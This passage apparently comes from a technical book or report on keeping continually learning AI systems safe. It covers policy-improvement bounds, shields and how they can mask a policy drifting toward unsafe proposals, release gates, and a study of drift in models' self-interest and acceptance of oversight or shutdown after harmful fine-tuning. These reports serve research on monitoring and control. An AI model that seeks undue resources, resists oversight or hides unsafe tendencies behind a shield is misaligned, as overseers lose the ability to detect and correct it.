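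The performance difference lemma averages over the states that the new policy will visit, which nobody has observed yet. Kakade and Langford's solution was to move only part of the way. Their new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and a more promising one with probability α. Because the two policies differ so little, they mostly visit the same states, and the error from using the old states has a limit. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from such mixtures to any pair of policies:

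J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected return. L is a forecast of J, equal to the old policy's return plus the new policy's expected advantages in the states the old policy visits. ε is the size of the largest advantage in any state, and α is now the largest shift in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. If the assistant asks about 51% of hard requests instead of 50%, the shift is 0.01. The last term is a penalty for basing the forecast on the old policy's states.

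A learner that always picks the policy with the highest right-hand side can't lower its expected return. The old policy is always an option, and its right-hand side equals the current return, so whichever policy the learner picks must be at least as good. The proof assumes exact advantage values and an unchanging environment.

The guarantee weakens over many updates. Suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that returns lie between 0 and 100. If the largest advantage is 0.1 and the policy shifts by 0.01, the penalty is 4 × 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.01² / 0.01², or about 0.4. This is small on a scale of 100, but after 250 such updates, or about three weeks at one update every two hours, the penalties total 99.

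In this example, the forecast gain is too small to outweigh the penalty. A shift of 0.01 can raise the expected advantage in a state by at most 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002, which adds up to 0.2 over a discounted run, half the penalty. The formula can guarantee an improvement only for shifts below about 0.005. The guaranteed gain is largest at a shift of about 0.0025, where it is at most 0.025. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the steps the theory recommends would be very small.

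These are worst cases, and real updates usually do much better. Even in the worst case, the lemma shows that a shift of 0.01 can't lower performance by more than 0.2, so falling from the top of the scale to the bottom would take at least 500 such updates. The practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and limits the average KL divergence between successive policies. Its policies tended to improve steadily on simulated robots and Atari games, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

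*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that uses the average shift instead of the largest one. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, then proved that a TRPO-style update lowers the expected return by at most

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the limit on average KL divergence and ε is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. If ε is again 0.1, a limit of 0.0002 keeps the average shift within 0.01 but allows a loss of about 20 in one update. A limit of 0.01 allows a loss of 140, more than the whole scale. The bound is so loose because a small average shift can conceal a complete change of behaviour in a few rare states.

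The 2015 formula is still a standard starting point, for example in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026). But all these results concern expected return, so an update can satisfy them and still lower the share of requests solved.

### Staying near a fixed policy

The operator can instead limit how far each new policy shifts from one fixed reference policy, such as the version that engineers tested before release. Possible losses then don't accumulate from update to update. With the same figures, both the tenth policy and the ten-thousandth stay within 0.2 of the reference policy's return.

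This limit also restricts how much measures outside the reward can worsen, because the lemma applies to them too. Suppose the reference policy answers everything and a fifth of users would return after being asked a question. With a limit of 0.01, the assistant can respond with a question to at most 1% of hard requests, so the share of solved requests can fall by only 0.04 percentage points instead of 4.2.

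The limit restricts gains as strictly as losses. If half the users come back, asking about every hard request would raise the average return by 0.12, but the assistant can gain only 0.0012. A looser limit allows more learning but gives a weaker guarantee. The learner must also stay close to the reference policy even if the environment changes and that policy becomes a poor one.

Keeping a policy close to a fixed reference policy also doesn't ensure steady improvement. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) points out that limiting the distance from a policy other than the one collecting the data breaks the guarantee of improvement. Its method keeps the usual limit around the data-collecting policy and adds a second one around a specially constructed policy. The paper warns that the guarantee may not hold if that second policy is chosen arbitrarily. The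 KL penalties developers often use with language models are weaker than either limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh them.

### Evidence before each update

Another approach is to test each proposed policy statistically before using it. In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published a method called high-confidence policy improvement. The operator chooses a minimum return, such as the current policy's, and an acceptable error rate, such as 5%. The method uses one part of the recorded data to find a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence limit on its return. If this limit is below the minimum, the method returns no new policy.

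The records come from the old policy, so each return needs a weight that reflects how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions. For n independent weighted returns within a range of width w, one standard lower limit is

average − w √(ln(1/f) / 2n),

where f is the error rate. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to ask about a hard request, half the users return, and the proposed policy always asks. Records of asking then count double and records of answering count zero, so the weighted returns lie between −1.8 and 1.8. The new policy is worth 0.405 on hard requests and the old one 0.1025. If the sample average is close to its true value, about 210 hard requests are enough to show the improvement with 95% confidence.

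If the old policy asks about only 1% of hard requests, each record of asking gets a weight of 100, and the same calculation requires about 135,000 hard requests. Better estimators can reduce this number, but in longer tasks the weights for each action multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the combined weight is about a million.

The error rate applies to each update separately. A system that updates every two hours makes 4,380 updates a year, so an error rate of 5% allows an average of up to 219 bad ones. Limiting the chance of even one bad update in the year to 5% takes only about four times as much data per test. Confirming an improvement a tenth as large takes 100 times as much data.

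The calculation also assumes that future conversations will resemble the recorded ones. At 1,000 hard requests a day, collecting 135,000 takes about four and a half months. If the company repairs its help pages just before the test, so that answers solve 90% of hard requests, answering is worth 0.8, but asking still looks better in the records. Adding older records wouldn't help. Using only recent records would help, but there may be too few of them to approve any change. The same problem arises if the system changes its users.

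Safe policy improvement methods change a baseline policy only where the data support the change. In a 2019 version by Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes, the new policy copies the baseline's probabilities for any action that has too few records in a given state. It can adjust the probabilities of the other actions to improve returns and, with high probability, will do at most slightly worse than the baseline overall. If returns range from −1 to 1, the formula above requires about 600 records of an action in a state to rule out an overestimate of more than 0.1 with 95% confidence.

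If the baseline never resets accounts, the new policy won't either. This avoids the risk of destroying records, but the company never finds out whether resets would have worked. The guarantee is also relative to the baseline in the recorded environment, so both policies can still get worse when the world changes.

Guarantees based on comparison with a baseline policy also weaken as tasks get longer. SPoRt, a 2025 method, limits how much likelier any action can be under the new policy than under a base policy. According to *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), SPoRt's bound on safety violations grows with the length of an episode until it is useless. For example, if each action can become up to 5% likelier, a sequence of 100 actions can become 131 times likelier. If the base policy has a 0.1% risk of violations, the new policy's risk is then guaranteed only to be at most about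 13%.

### Constraints on expected harm

Operators can also keep harms separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process gives actions costs as well as rewards, and the agent maximizes its return using only policies whose expected cost is at most some limit d, however much reward other policies would earn. For the support assistant, each wrong answer could have a cost of 1, with a limit of 10 per 100 conversations. Answering everything produces 16 wrong answers, so if half the users return, the assistant must ask about at least 52% of hard requests to stay within the limit.

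Achiam and colleagues built a learning rule for such problems. At each update, it seeks the highest expected advantage among policies that satisfy the cost limit according to a forecast and that stay within an average KL divergence of δ from the current policy. If the update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99, ε_C = 0.1 and δ = 0.0002, a limit of 5 on the discounted cost guarantees only that the actual cost is below about 25. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the limit if the first policy satisfies it, but they note that its steps might be small when γ is close to 1. They therefore use the looser version in practice.

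Such a constraint, like a limit on regret, doesn't rule out individual disasters, and it covers only the harms that someone has assigned a cost. Anisimov and colleagues also point out that such methods don't ensure that a policy stays safe on an earlier task after adapting to a new one.

### Shields and what they can hide

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its three usual parts: a monitor that measures how close the system is to danger, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for switching between the learner and the fallback. The shield works separately from the learner's weights, so its guarantee still holds after any number of updates, which makes it especially suitable for systems that keep learning.

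The shield can give this guarantee only if it has a model of the consequences of actions. To prevent resets of accounts without a backup, it needs a reliable record of which accounts have one. To stop a vehicle from hitting a wall, it has to predict the vehicle's motion, because an action that is harmless now can make a collision unavoidable two seconds later. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out a danger or becomes outdated. An adequate model may not exist for conversation, because it would have to predict which replies will encourage a gambler.

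Anisimov and colleagues reasonably object that a shield doesn't make the learned policy itself safe and may hide that the policy is forgetting safe behaviour. If the learner proposed dangerous actions more and more often, a company that counts only harmful outcomes wouldn't notice until the shield failed or someone removed it.

A shield can encourage unsafe proposals. Suppose the assistant proposes a reset, the shield makes it ask a question instead, and the conversation goes well. If the learning rule credits the return to the proposal, the assistant will propose resets more often. Crediting the action the system actually took, or penalizing each override, would prevent this.

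Operators can avoid masking by logging every override. In a simulation by Cao and colleagues, a learner had to balance a pole on a cart 10 or 20 centimetres away from the position that the fallback controller aimed for. The rate of interventions fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, so the learner still depended on the shield. The experiments by Anisimov and colleagues had no shield, so they don't show how often masking happens. With or without masking, the shield protects users for as long as it works, and a policy that is safe by itself would add a second layer of protection.

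### SafeAdapt's certified region

Anisimov and colleagues designed SafeAdapt to provide this second layer. It starts with a policy that is safe on an original task and a function that labels actions as unsafe if they have any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. It searches for a range around each network weight so that every combination of weights within the ranges is safe on that task. To check this, it carries the ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates the worst possible outputs. The learner can then adapt to a new task with any gradient method. After each step, SafeAdapt moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of the range.

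The check requires the combined probability of the safe actions to exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any state that also has unsafe ones. When M is 2, for instance, the threshold is two thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one third, and the unsafe actions together have less than one third, so the most likely action is safe.

The proof requires a finite list of states, a safe action in every state on it, and a starting policy that passes the check. It also assumes that the system always takes its most likely action, so the guarantee doesn't cover exploration during use. For example, a policy counts as safe even if it gives the only safe action a probability of 25% and each of four unsafe actions 18.75%. A system that explored by sampling from these probabilities would act unsafely three times out of four.

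Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the holes move in the new task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the apples move. They compared SafeAdapt with a frozen policy, ordinary training with PPO, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the original task. The results are averages over 10 runs.

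| World and method | Original task: risky states handled safely | Original task: safe episodes | Original task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, frozen policy | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, frozen policy | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
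| Poisoned Apple, PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt stayed safe on the original task without losing reward on the new one. However, its reward on the original Poisoned Apple task fell by more than half, so it preserved safety better than skill. These results came from worlds of 16 and 25 squares. On a lake with 64 squares, the largest in the study, SafeAdapt succeeded on the new task in 88% of runs, while the two less safe learning methods succeeded in every run. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units, and each experiment changed the task only once.

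The certificate covers the original task and doesn't make the new one safe. In Frozen Lake, the agent's input includes a label for the current task, so it can learn different behaviour for each. If the ice changed and the input had no such label, an action that the certificate requires could lead straight into a new hole.

For language models, the available evidence about safe regions comes from measurement. Bach and colleagues add random changes to a model's weights in 100 directions and record how often attacks succeed. They cite earlier work which found that, at the edge of the safe region, a small further change makes safety collapse. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples with unusually large gradients reduced its safety score on this test from 78.5 to 48.8, while examples with gradients near the median reduced it only to 65.5. The test can help engineers choose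 training data, but checking 100 random directions can't show that the next update will be safe.

### AutoSafe's blended control

Cao and colleagues try to keep the protection of a shield without its disruptive effect on learning. When a shield substitutes a fixed safe action, the result no longer depends on what the learner proposed, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. Their system, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead:

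action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

AutoSafe learns the policy together with a parameter p, which sets how late the safe controller takes over. The safe controller's share of control, λ, rises as the system approaches the boundary, where the safe controller has full control. When half the margin remains, λ is 38% for p = 1 and almost zero for p = 25, the two ends of the range in the experiments. Random variation in the learned action shrinks as λ rises, so the system explores less near danger.

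The safe controller and the boundary come from a simplified linear model of the machine, which engineers must supply in advance. Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood glucose, flying a quadrotor to a target and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. They used 100,000 to a million training steps and five runs per method. The table shows the average return, then the average number of safety violations, for AutoSafe and three of the seven comparison methods.

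| Method | Cart and pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 478.6 / 74 | −155.0 / 24 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 601.5 / 1,896 |
| Constraint learned from violations | 474.9 / 99 | −192.6 / 24 | 0.0 / 262,756 | 17.9 / 17,825 |
| Shield with hard switching | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

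AutoSafe had no violations on any task. Its largest advantage was on the quadrotor, where the best comparison method, another kind of shield, had a return of 132.4. Its lead on the walking robot is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs was 758. On a real cart and pole, AutoSafe improved over three training runs while a small onboard computer chose actions 50 times a second.

The hard-switching shield used the same linear safety model as AutoSafe but still averaged 50 violations on the quadrotor, so the model's certificate didn't fully apply to the simulated machine. AutoSafe may have avoided violations largely because it intervened earlier, and five runs per task are evidence of safety but not proof. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate model can limit performance and that engineers may need to adapt the safe controller when constraints or disturbances change.

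Blending also requires actions that can be averaged, such as forces or insulin doses. Deleting a customer's records can't be meaningfully averaged with asking a question, so the support assistant would need an ordinary shield.

### Rolling back

If these limits fail, the operator can return to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The same observations are then guaranteed to produce exactly the same action probabilities as before, as long as the operator also restores everything else that shapes the system's behaviour, including its notes and standing instructions.

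How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. If a fault affects 1% of responses in a product that handles 400 million requests a day, and the company takes three days to detect and undo it, users receive 12 million faulty responses.

Rolling back a policy also doesn't undo its effects on the world. Suppose 55% of the news service's users initially prefer topic A, but the service shows topic B for ten periods and then returns to a checkpoint that always shows A. By then 81% prefer B, so the old policy satisfies 19% of users instead of 55%. If it keeps showing A, tastes take about six periods to return to where they started. Similarly, a company that restores an earlier pricing program may face competitors that have adapted to the later one. If an assistant has destroyed a customer's only records, restoring the assistant won't recover them.

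The cause of the fault can also survive a rollback. Conversations from the faulty period stay in the logs, and training on them may teach the restored policy the same behaviour. If Cursor had rolled Composer back but continued to discard broken tool calls from the training data, training would have favoured those calls again. The old checkpoint may also no longer suit the current environment, just as the early pendulum policies failed once the joint had rusted. Operators therefore need to test a checkpoint under current conditions before relying on it as a fallback.

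## Why test results expire

When a company retests an old checkpoint, the policy is the same as in the last test, although the world may have changed. If the system keeps learning, the policy will have changed too. Composer can get a new version every five hours, so if a set of tests takes a week, more than thirty newer versions may be released before the results arrive.

### What is under test

Calling a learning assistant safe can mean that its current checkpoint rarely harms today's users, or that its learning rule won't produce a harmful policy from any feedback it is likely to receive. Testers can check a checkpoint by running it on many requests. To check a learning rule, they have to let the assistant learn, so each trial is a whole run with thousands of conversations and many checkpoints.

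Testing a learning rule takes much more work than testing a checkpoint. If a system fails with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is just under 5%, so testers who see no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Software can run 3,000 conversations with a checkpoint in an afternoon, but each trial of a learning rule is a complete run of the learning process. Behdin and colleagues repeated their pendulum experiment 30 times, and even 30 runs without a failure would only give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%. A company with one deployed assistant has only one run, and it can't repeat that run with the same users.

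The trials must also be independent. If the testers write 500 questions and rephrase each five times, they have 3,000 prompts. But if the assistant treats all versions of a question alike, the testers have only 500 independent trials, and the limit rises to 0.6%.

The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), written for the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, calls a system locked if its behaviour stays fixed after release and adaptive if it changes. Its example of an adaptive system is reinforcement learning. It places chatbots in between, because developers fix the weights but replace them from time to time. The syllabus treats an updated locked system as a new system that normally needs a fresh round of tests, so a product with a release every five hours would normally need 1,752 rounds a year.

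### Why a pass doesn't carry over

A test result holds for the checkpoint that was tested, and learning can change which failures are possible. In *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems*, Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley (2018) illustrate this with a diagram of everything a system might do before and after a round of learning. Before learning, its behaviour covers seven areas, three of which break a hard rule, such as a legal limit. Learning removes three areas and adds three new ones. Four areas now break a hard rule, two of them new, so testers who had found every violation before the update would know about only half of the current ones. The system has also lost one area of acceptable behaviour, which Abbass and colleagues suggest could be due to forgetting.

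Testers also have to decide whether to leave learning switched on. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues point out that an adaptive system may change during a test or because of it. Suppose the support assistant's answers solve 80% of hard requests, so answering has a value of 0.6. Suppose also that half of all real users return after being asked a question, so asking has a value of 0.405. If the assistant learns from paid testers, who always return, its estimate for asking approaches 0.81, and it ends the test choosing to ask rather than answer. It would then have to correct this mistake on real users.

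Testing a copy and discarding it afterwards avoids the problem, but the copy shows only how the learning rule responds to testers. A test with learning switched off can't detect faults in the learning itself. The simulated walking robot would have passed such a test at its peak, before its later collapse. Such a test can also underestimate a policy that keeps learning. The early pendulum checkpoints failed on a rusted joint, although the learner coped.

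Test inputs are also hard to choose, because future inputs depend on future policies. Felderer and Ramler (2021), in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, note that tests on historical data can't fully represent the future and give no direct feedback from users. The gap is wider when the policy changes. If the old assistant always answered hard requests instead of asking a question, replaying its logs can't show how users respond when a new version asks one. If the policy also changes its users, as the news service's does, a test with the first day's mix of users goes out of date, and the correct mix depends on what the service has shown since.

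Finally, testers may lack a clear test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result for an input. The ISO/IEC technical report *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) identifies this as the main challenge in testing AI systems and lists self-learning as a separate challenge. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues explain that the two are connected because a self-learning system's correct behaviour changes over time, so the initial expected results can quickly become invalid. For example, a test might require the support assistant to ask about every hard request. If the company then repairs its help pages and the assistant learns to answer those requests, it will fail the test because it has improved.

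Testers can check limits and relationships instead of exact answers. An autonomous car should always stop within a maximum distance, however it brakes. In metamorphic testing, a tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, rewording a refund request shouldn't change the refund amount. Such checks remain valid after an update, so testers can follow Dussa-Zieger and colleagues' advice to rerun an automated set of tests on core functions after every significant change. But these tests cover only the properties that someone thought to write down. Felderer and Ramler add that automated tests are expensive to maintain when the system under test changes, and that testing self-learning systems still raises many open issues.

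Abbass and colleagues go further and propose testing a system throughout its life with "watchdog" programs. These programs present the system with invented situations, observe its choices without letting them take effect, and block unsafe actions in real use, much as a shield does. They describe a design but don't report an experiment. They acknowledge that finding a situation that provokes a particular behaviour can be computationally very hard, so a user may encounter a new failure before a watchdog finds it.

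### Gates that run 1,752 times a year

Even a good release gate will let some harmful candidates through if a company uses it often enough. Suppose a system produces a candidate every five hours, 2% of candidates are harmful, and the gate catches 90% of these. Of the 1,752 candidates in a year, about 35 are harmful, and three or four of them reach users. Each is in use for at least five hours. The harm may last longer, because the next update starts from the harmful version's weights.

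This calculation assumes that harmful candidates appear at random. If the reward favours a harmful behaviour, the learner will keep producing candidates that show it. A gate that catches such candidates 90% of the time has a 65% chance of letting at least one through in ten attempts, which take about two days. If the gate has no test for the behaviour, the first such candidate gets through. OpenAI's gate, for example, had no test for sycophancy.

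A stricter test also blocks good updates. If an updated policy must complete 3,000 trials without a failure, one with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes only 5% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.01% still fails the test about a quarter of the time. The company must then either keep the older policy or repeat the test, and repeated attempts weaken the guarantee.

Small losses are harder to stop than large ones. A company might accept a candidate if its solution rate is at most 0.2 percentage points below the previous version's. Fifty releases that each lose 0.2 points would all pass, and together they would lower the solution rate from 84% to 74% in just over ten days. Comparing every candidate with one fixed baseline prevents this, because the total loss can't exceed 0.2 points.

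That holds only if the company can measure such a small difference. With 1,000 conversations for each version, the standard error of the comparison is 1.6 points, eight times the tolerance. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes about 270,000 conversations for each version. Cursor Tab receives that many requests in about a minute, but a small company might need months.

### Bio-creep in medical software

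Medical researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial only has to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. If each approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for software updates in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

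They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. In the simulations, an update was acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

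A developer can satisfy this requirement while making the product worse. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching roles at every update. Every update was acceptable, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower.

Feng and colleagues compared several approval rules, running each simulation 50 times. In the table, "declining updates" is the simulation just described, with 200 rounds. In "mixed updates", proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. In "more data", the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patients. The first two results columns show sensitivity at the end of the run, and the last shows average sensitivity over the whole run.

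| Approval rule | Declining updates, final | Mixed updates, final | More data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Approve everything | No useful predictions | 71.1% | 92.2% |

Comparing each candidate only with the current version led to bio-creep when updates were getting worse. The rule approved about ten versions, counting the original, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Comparing candidates with the original stopped that decline. But when updates first improved the product and later damaged it, the product could lose most of its gains and still be acceptable compared with the weak first version. Requiring a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved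 so far avoided both problems.

The last column shows the drawback of caution. When updates were honest attempts to learn from more data, approving everything gave patients the best average results by a wide margin. The careful rules caught up by the end of the run, but patients had less accurate software in the meantime. Whether caution or rapid learning is better therefore depends on where the updates come from. A learner with a flawed reward is more like the developer whose updates get worse, although its own records would show improvement.

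The rule that compares a candidate with every approved version also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive rounds at or below 0.2. Each test uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. Without this window, the allowance would run out and the rule would approve almost nothing. At one round every five hours, the limit still permits about 23 bad approvals a year. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and suggest that human experts might carry out a full review every couple of years.

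Their guarantee also assumes that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. In another simulation, each version's performance rose and fell over time, and proposals were worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain moments. The careful rule approved some of them at those moments and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules for shifting data. It also allows for manufacturers that use past data to change how they produce updates, as a learning rule is designed to do.

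### Testing adaptation and memory

Besides using a gate to compare checkpoints, testers can examine how a learner responds to change before they release it. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) presents AlphaTest, a tool that changes a trained agent's environment and lets the agent keep learning there for a fixed time. If the agent adapts, the tool returns it to the original environment to check for regression, the loss of an ability it had before.

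One of their examples is balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, for at most 500 steps, and an average of 475 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task. Testers can make the task harder by increasing the mass of the cart or the pole, the length of the pole, or the friction. Here, the agent has adapted if it averages at least 380 in the new environment, about 20% below the usual standard. It has avoided regression if it still averages at least 450 in the old one.

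Each test requires a full training run, so trying every combination of masses and lengths would take too long. AlphaTest first multiplies the values until the agent can no longer adapt. It then tries values halfway between a success and a failure until the two are within, say, 5% of each other. If an agent adapts to a cart of mass 2 but not to one of mass 4, four or five more tests will locate the boundary. Learning is partly random, so the tool repeats each test with different random seeds and counts an environment as a success if the agent adapts in most of the runs. It estimates the results for untested combinations from their neighbours and reports how much of the range the agent can adapt to.

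Biagiola and Tonella applied the tool to three learning algorithms in four simulated control environments. For a continual learner, testing the learning rule this way is more informative than retesting the starting checkpoint. A developer could use the result to decide which changes the system may handle by itself and which should trigger a switch to a fallback policy.

The standard of success is lenient, though, because an agent only has to adapt in a simple majority of runs. An agent that fails in 40% of runs still passes, and a company that deploys one learner could easily get one of the bad runs. Users of the tool can raise the threshold, but another limitation is harder to fix. Each test makes a single change to the original environment, whereas a deployed learner goes through one change after another and may lose plasticity along the way.

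### Lyft's switchback experiments

Simulations need a model of the environment, and nobody has an exact model of a city's drivers and riders. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft relied on extensive switchback experiments to check the safety and performance of its learning system before a global rollout. They quote Lyft's researchers as saying "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

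An ordinary A/B test would assign half the riders to the new matching system and half to the old one, but both halves share drivers. If the new system sends the nearest driver to one of its riders, a rider in the other half waits longer. The new system then looks better partly because it has lengthened waits under the old one. A switchback experiment avoids this by switching an entire market back and forth between the two systems and comparing the periods.

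This design lets the policy keep learning during the test, so the comparison measures what the learning rule did over several weeks, including its mistakes while adapting, rather than what one checkpoint did. But the sample is much smaller. Two weeks of hourly switches give 336 hours to compare, no matter how many million rides take place, and neighbouring hours are not fully independent. After each switch, drivers also start from wherever the other system left them.

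The last problem affects the forecast as well as the measurement. During the experiment, the old system controls the market about half the time, so the learner doesn't operate in a city where its own matches have determined where drivers are all day until after a full rollout. Lyft could check this by continuing to switch the system off for short periods, which would also show whether the benefit lasts. Felderer and Ramler warn that testing on real users needs clear limits where failures could injure people, as with self-driving cars.

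### Tuning without seeing the future

Published results can also make learners look better than they will be in use, because researchers often choose an algorithm's settings (hyperparameters), such as the step size and the size of the network, with knowledge that no operator has. According to *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, researchers usually run an agent for its entire lifetime with many different settings and report the best result. For a program that plays Atari games, a lifetime might be 200 million frames. An operator who deploys a learner for three years can't repeat those years to find the best step size.

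Mesbahi therefore allows only the first k percent of an agent's lifetime for tuning. The agent then keeps the chosen settings for the rest of its lifetime. If k is 1, an operator who plans to use a system for three years has 11 days to choose the settings.

Two common algorithms performed poorly in tests that allowed 1% of the agent's lifetime for tuning. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, did poorly in a changing game of catching objects and in a pole-balancing task without resets. Soft actor-critic, which combines a policy with learned action values, did poorly when its task switched from making a four-legged robot walk to making it run. In a larger simulated world, DQN performed poorly even with 20% for tuning.

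Tuning on a short early period fails partly because the start of an agent's lifetime is unlike the rest. A large step size can help the agent learn quickly in the first 1% of its lifetime and still damage its network later. Methods that preserve plasticity, including penalties on large weights and on weights that move far from their initial values, helped under Mesbahi's restriction on tuning. This suggests that remedies for plasticity loss don't depend entirely on tuning with hindsight.

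Mesbahi later co-wrote the position paper by Behdin and colleagues in favour of continual learning, so this evidence doesn't come from an opponent of the idea. It comes from small simulated tasks and can't show how much short tuning would harm a large language model's performance. But it does give readers a reason to ask, when someone claims that a learner improved over a long run, whether its designers chose the settings before or after seeing that run.

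### Measuring a change in disposition

Operators of language models also want to know whether an update has changed how a model behaves outside the tasks it is learning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Part of any measured change is noise, because a model gives different answers when asked the same question twice. Kaplan designed a test that measures this noise.

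Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question has six wordings. Another 35 questions are harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A second language model labels each reply as aligned or not, and Kaplan measures drift as the change in the share of aligned replies. When he calculates uncertainty, he treats the six wordings of a question as one unit because their answers tend to agree.

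The central check is a null test, in which each model answers every question twice and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. Kaplan ran this test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and little from the model that labelled them, so asking more questions improves precision more than using a better labelling model.

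To see how well the test detects a real change, Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers and compared each result with the same model trained only on correct ones. Qwen can reason in writing before it replies. With 75% harmful answers in training, its share of aligned replies on self-interest fell by 1.2 points when it reasoned first, too little to distinguish from zero. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the share fell by 30.4 points with the same weights. The share of harmful replies to new medical questions was 2% with reasoning and 42% without it. Llama, which has no separate reasoning stage, fell by 18.6 points on self-interest.

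A test result therefore applies to a checkpoint and the settings it was tested with. If a company tests a model with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money, the result no longer applies, even though the weights are the same. Users of a product that always reasons first would have seen little of this drift, but the next update would start from the altered weights.

The null test is especially important when releases are frequent. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 88 of 1,752 unchanged versions a year for each disposition it measures. It would also miss small changes. To be detected 80% of the time in Kaplan's test, a drift in self-interest had to be at least about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For harmful requests, the threshold was between 11 and 23 points. Halving any of these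 thresholds would require four times as many questions. If a learner lost 0.2 points with every release, comparing neighbouring versions would almost never reveal the loss. Measured against a fixed reference version, the loss would reach 3 points after 15 releases, or about three days.

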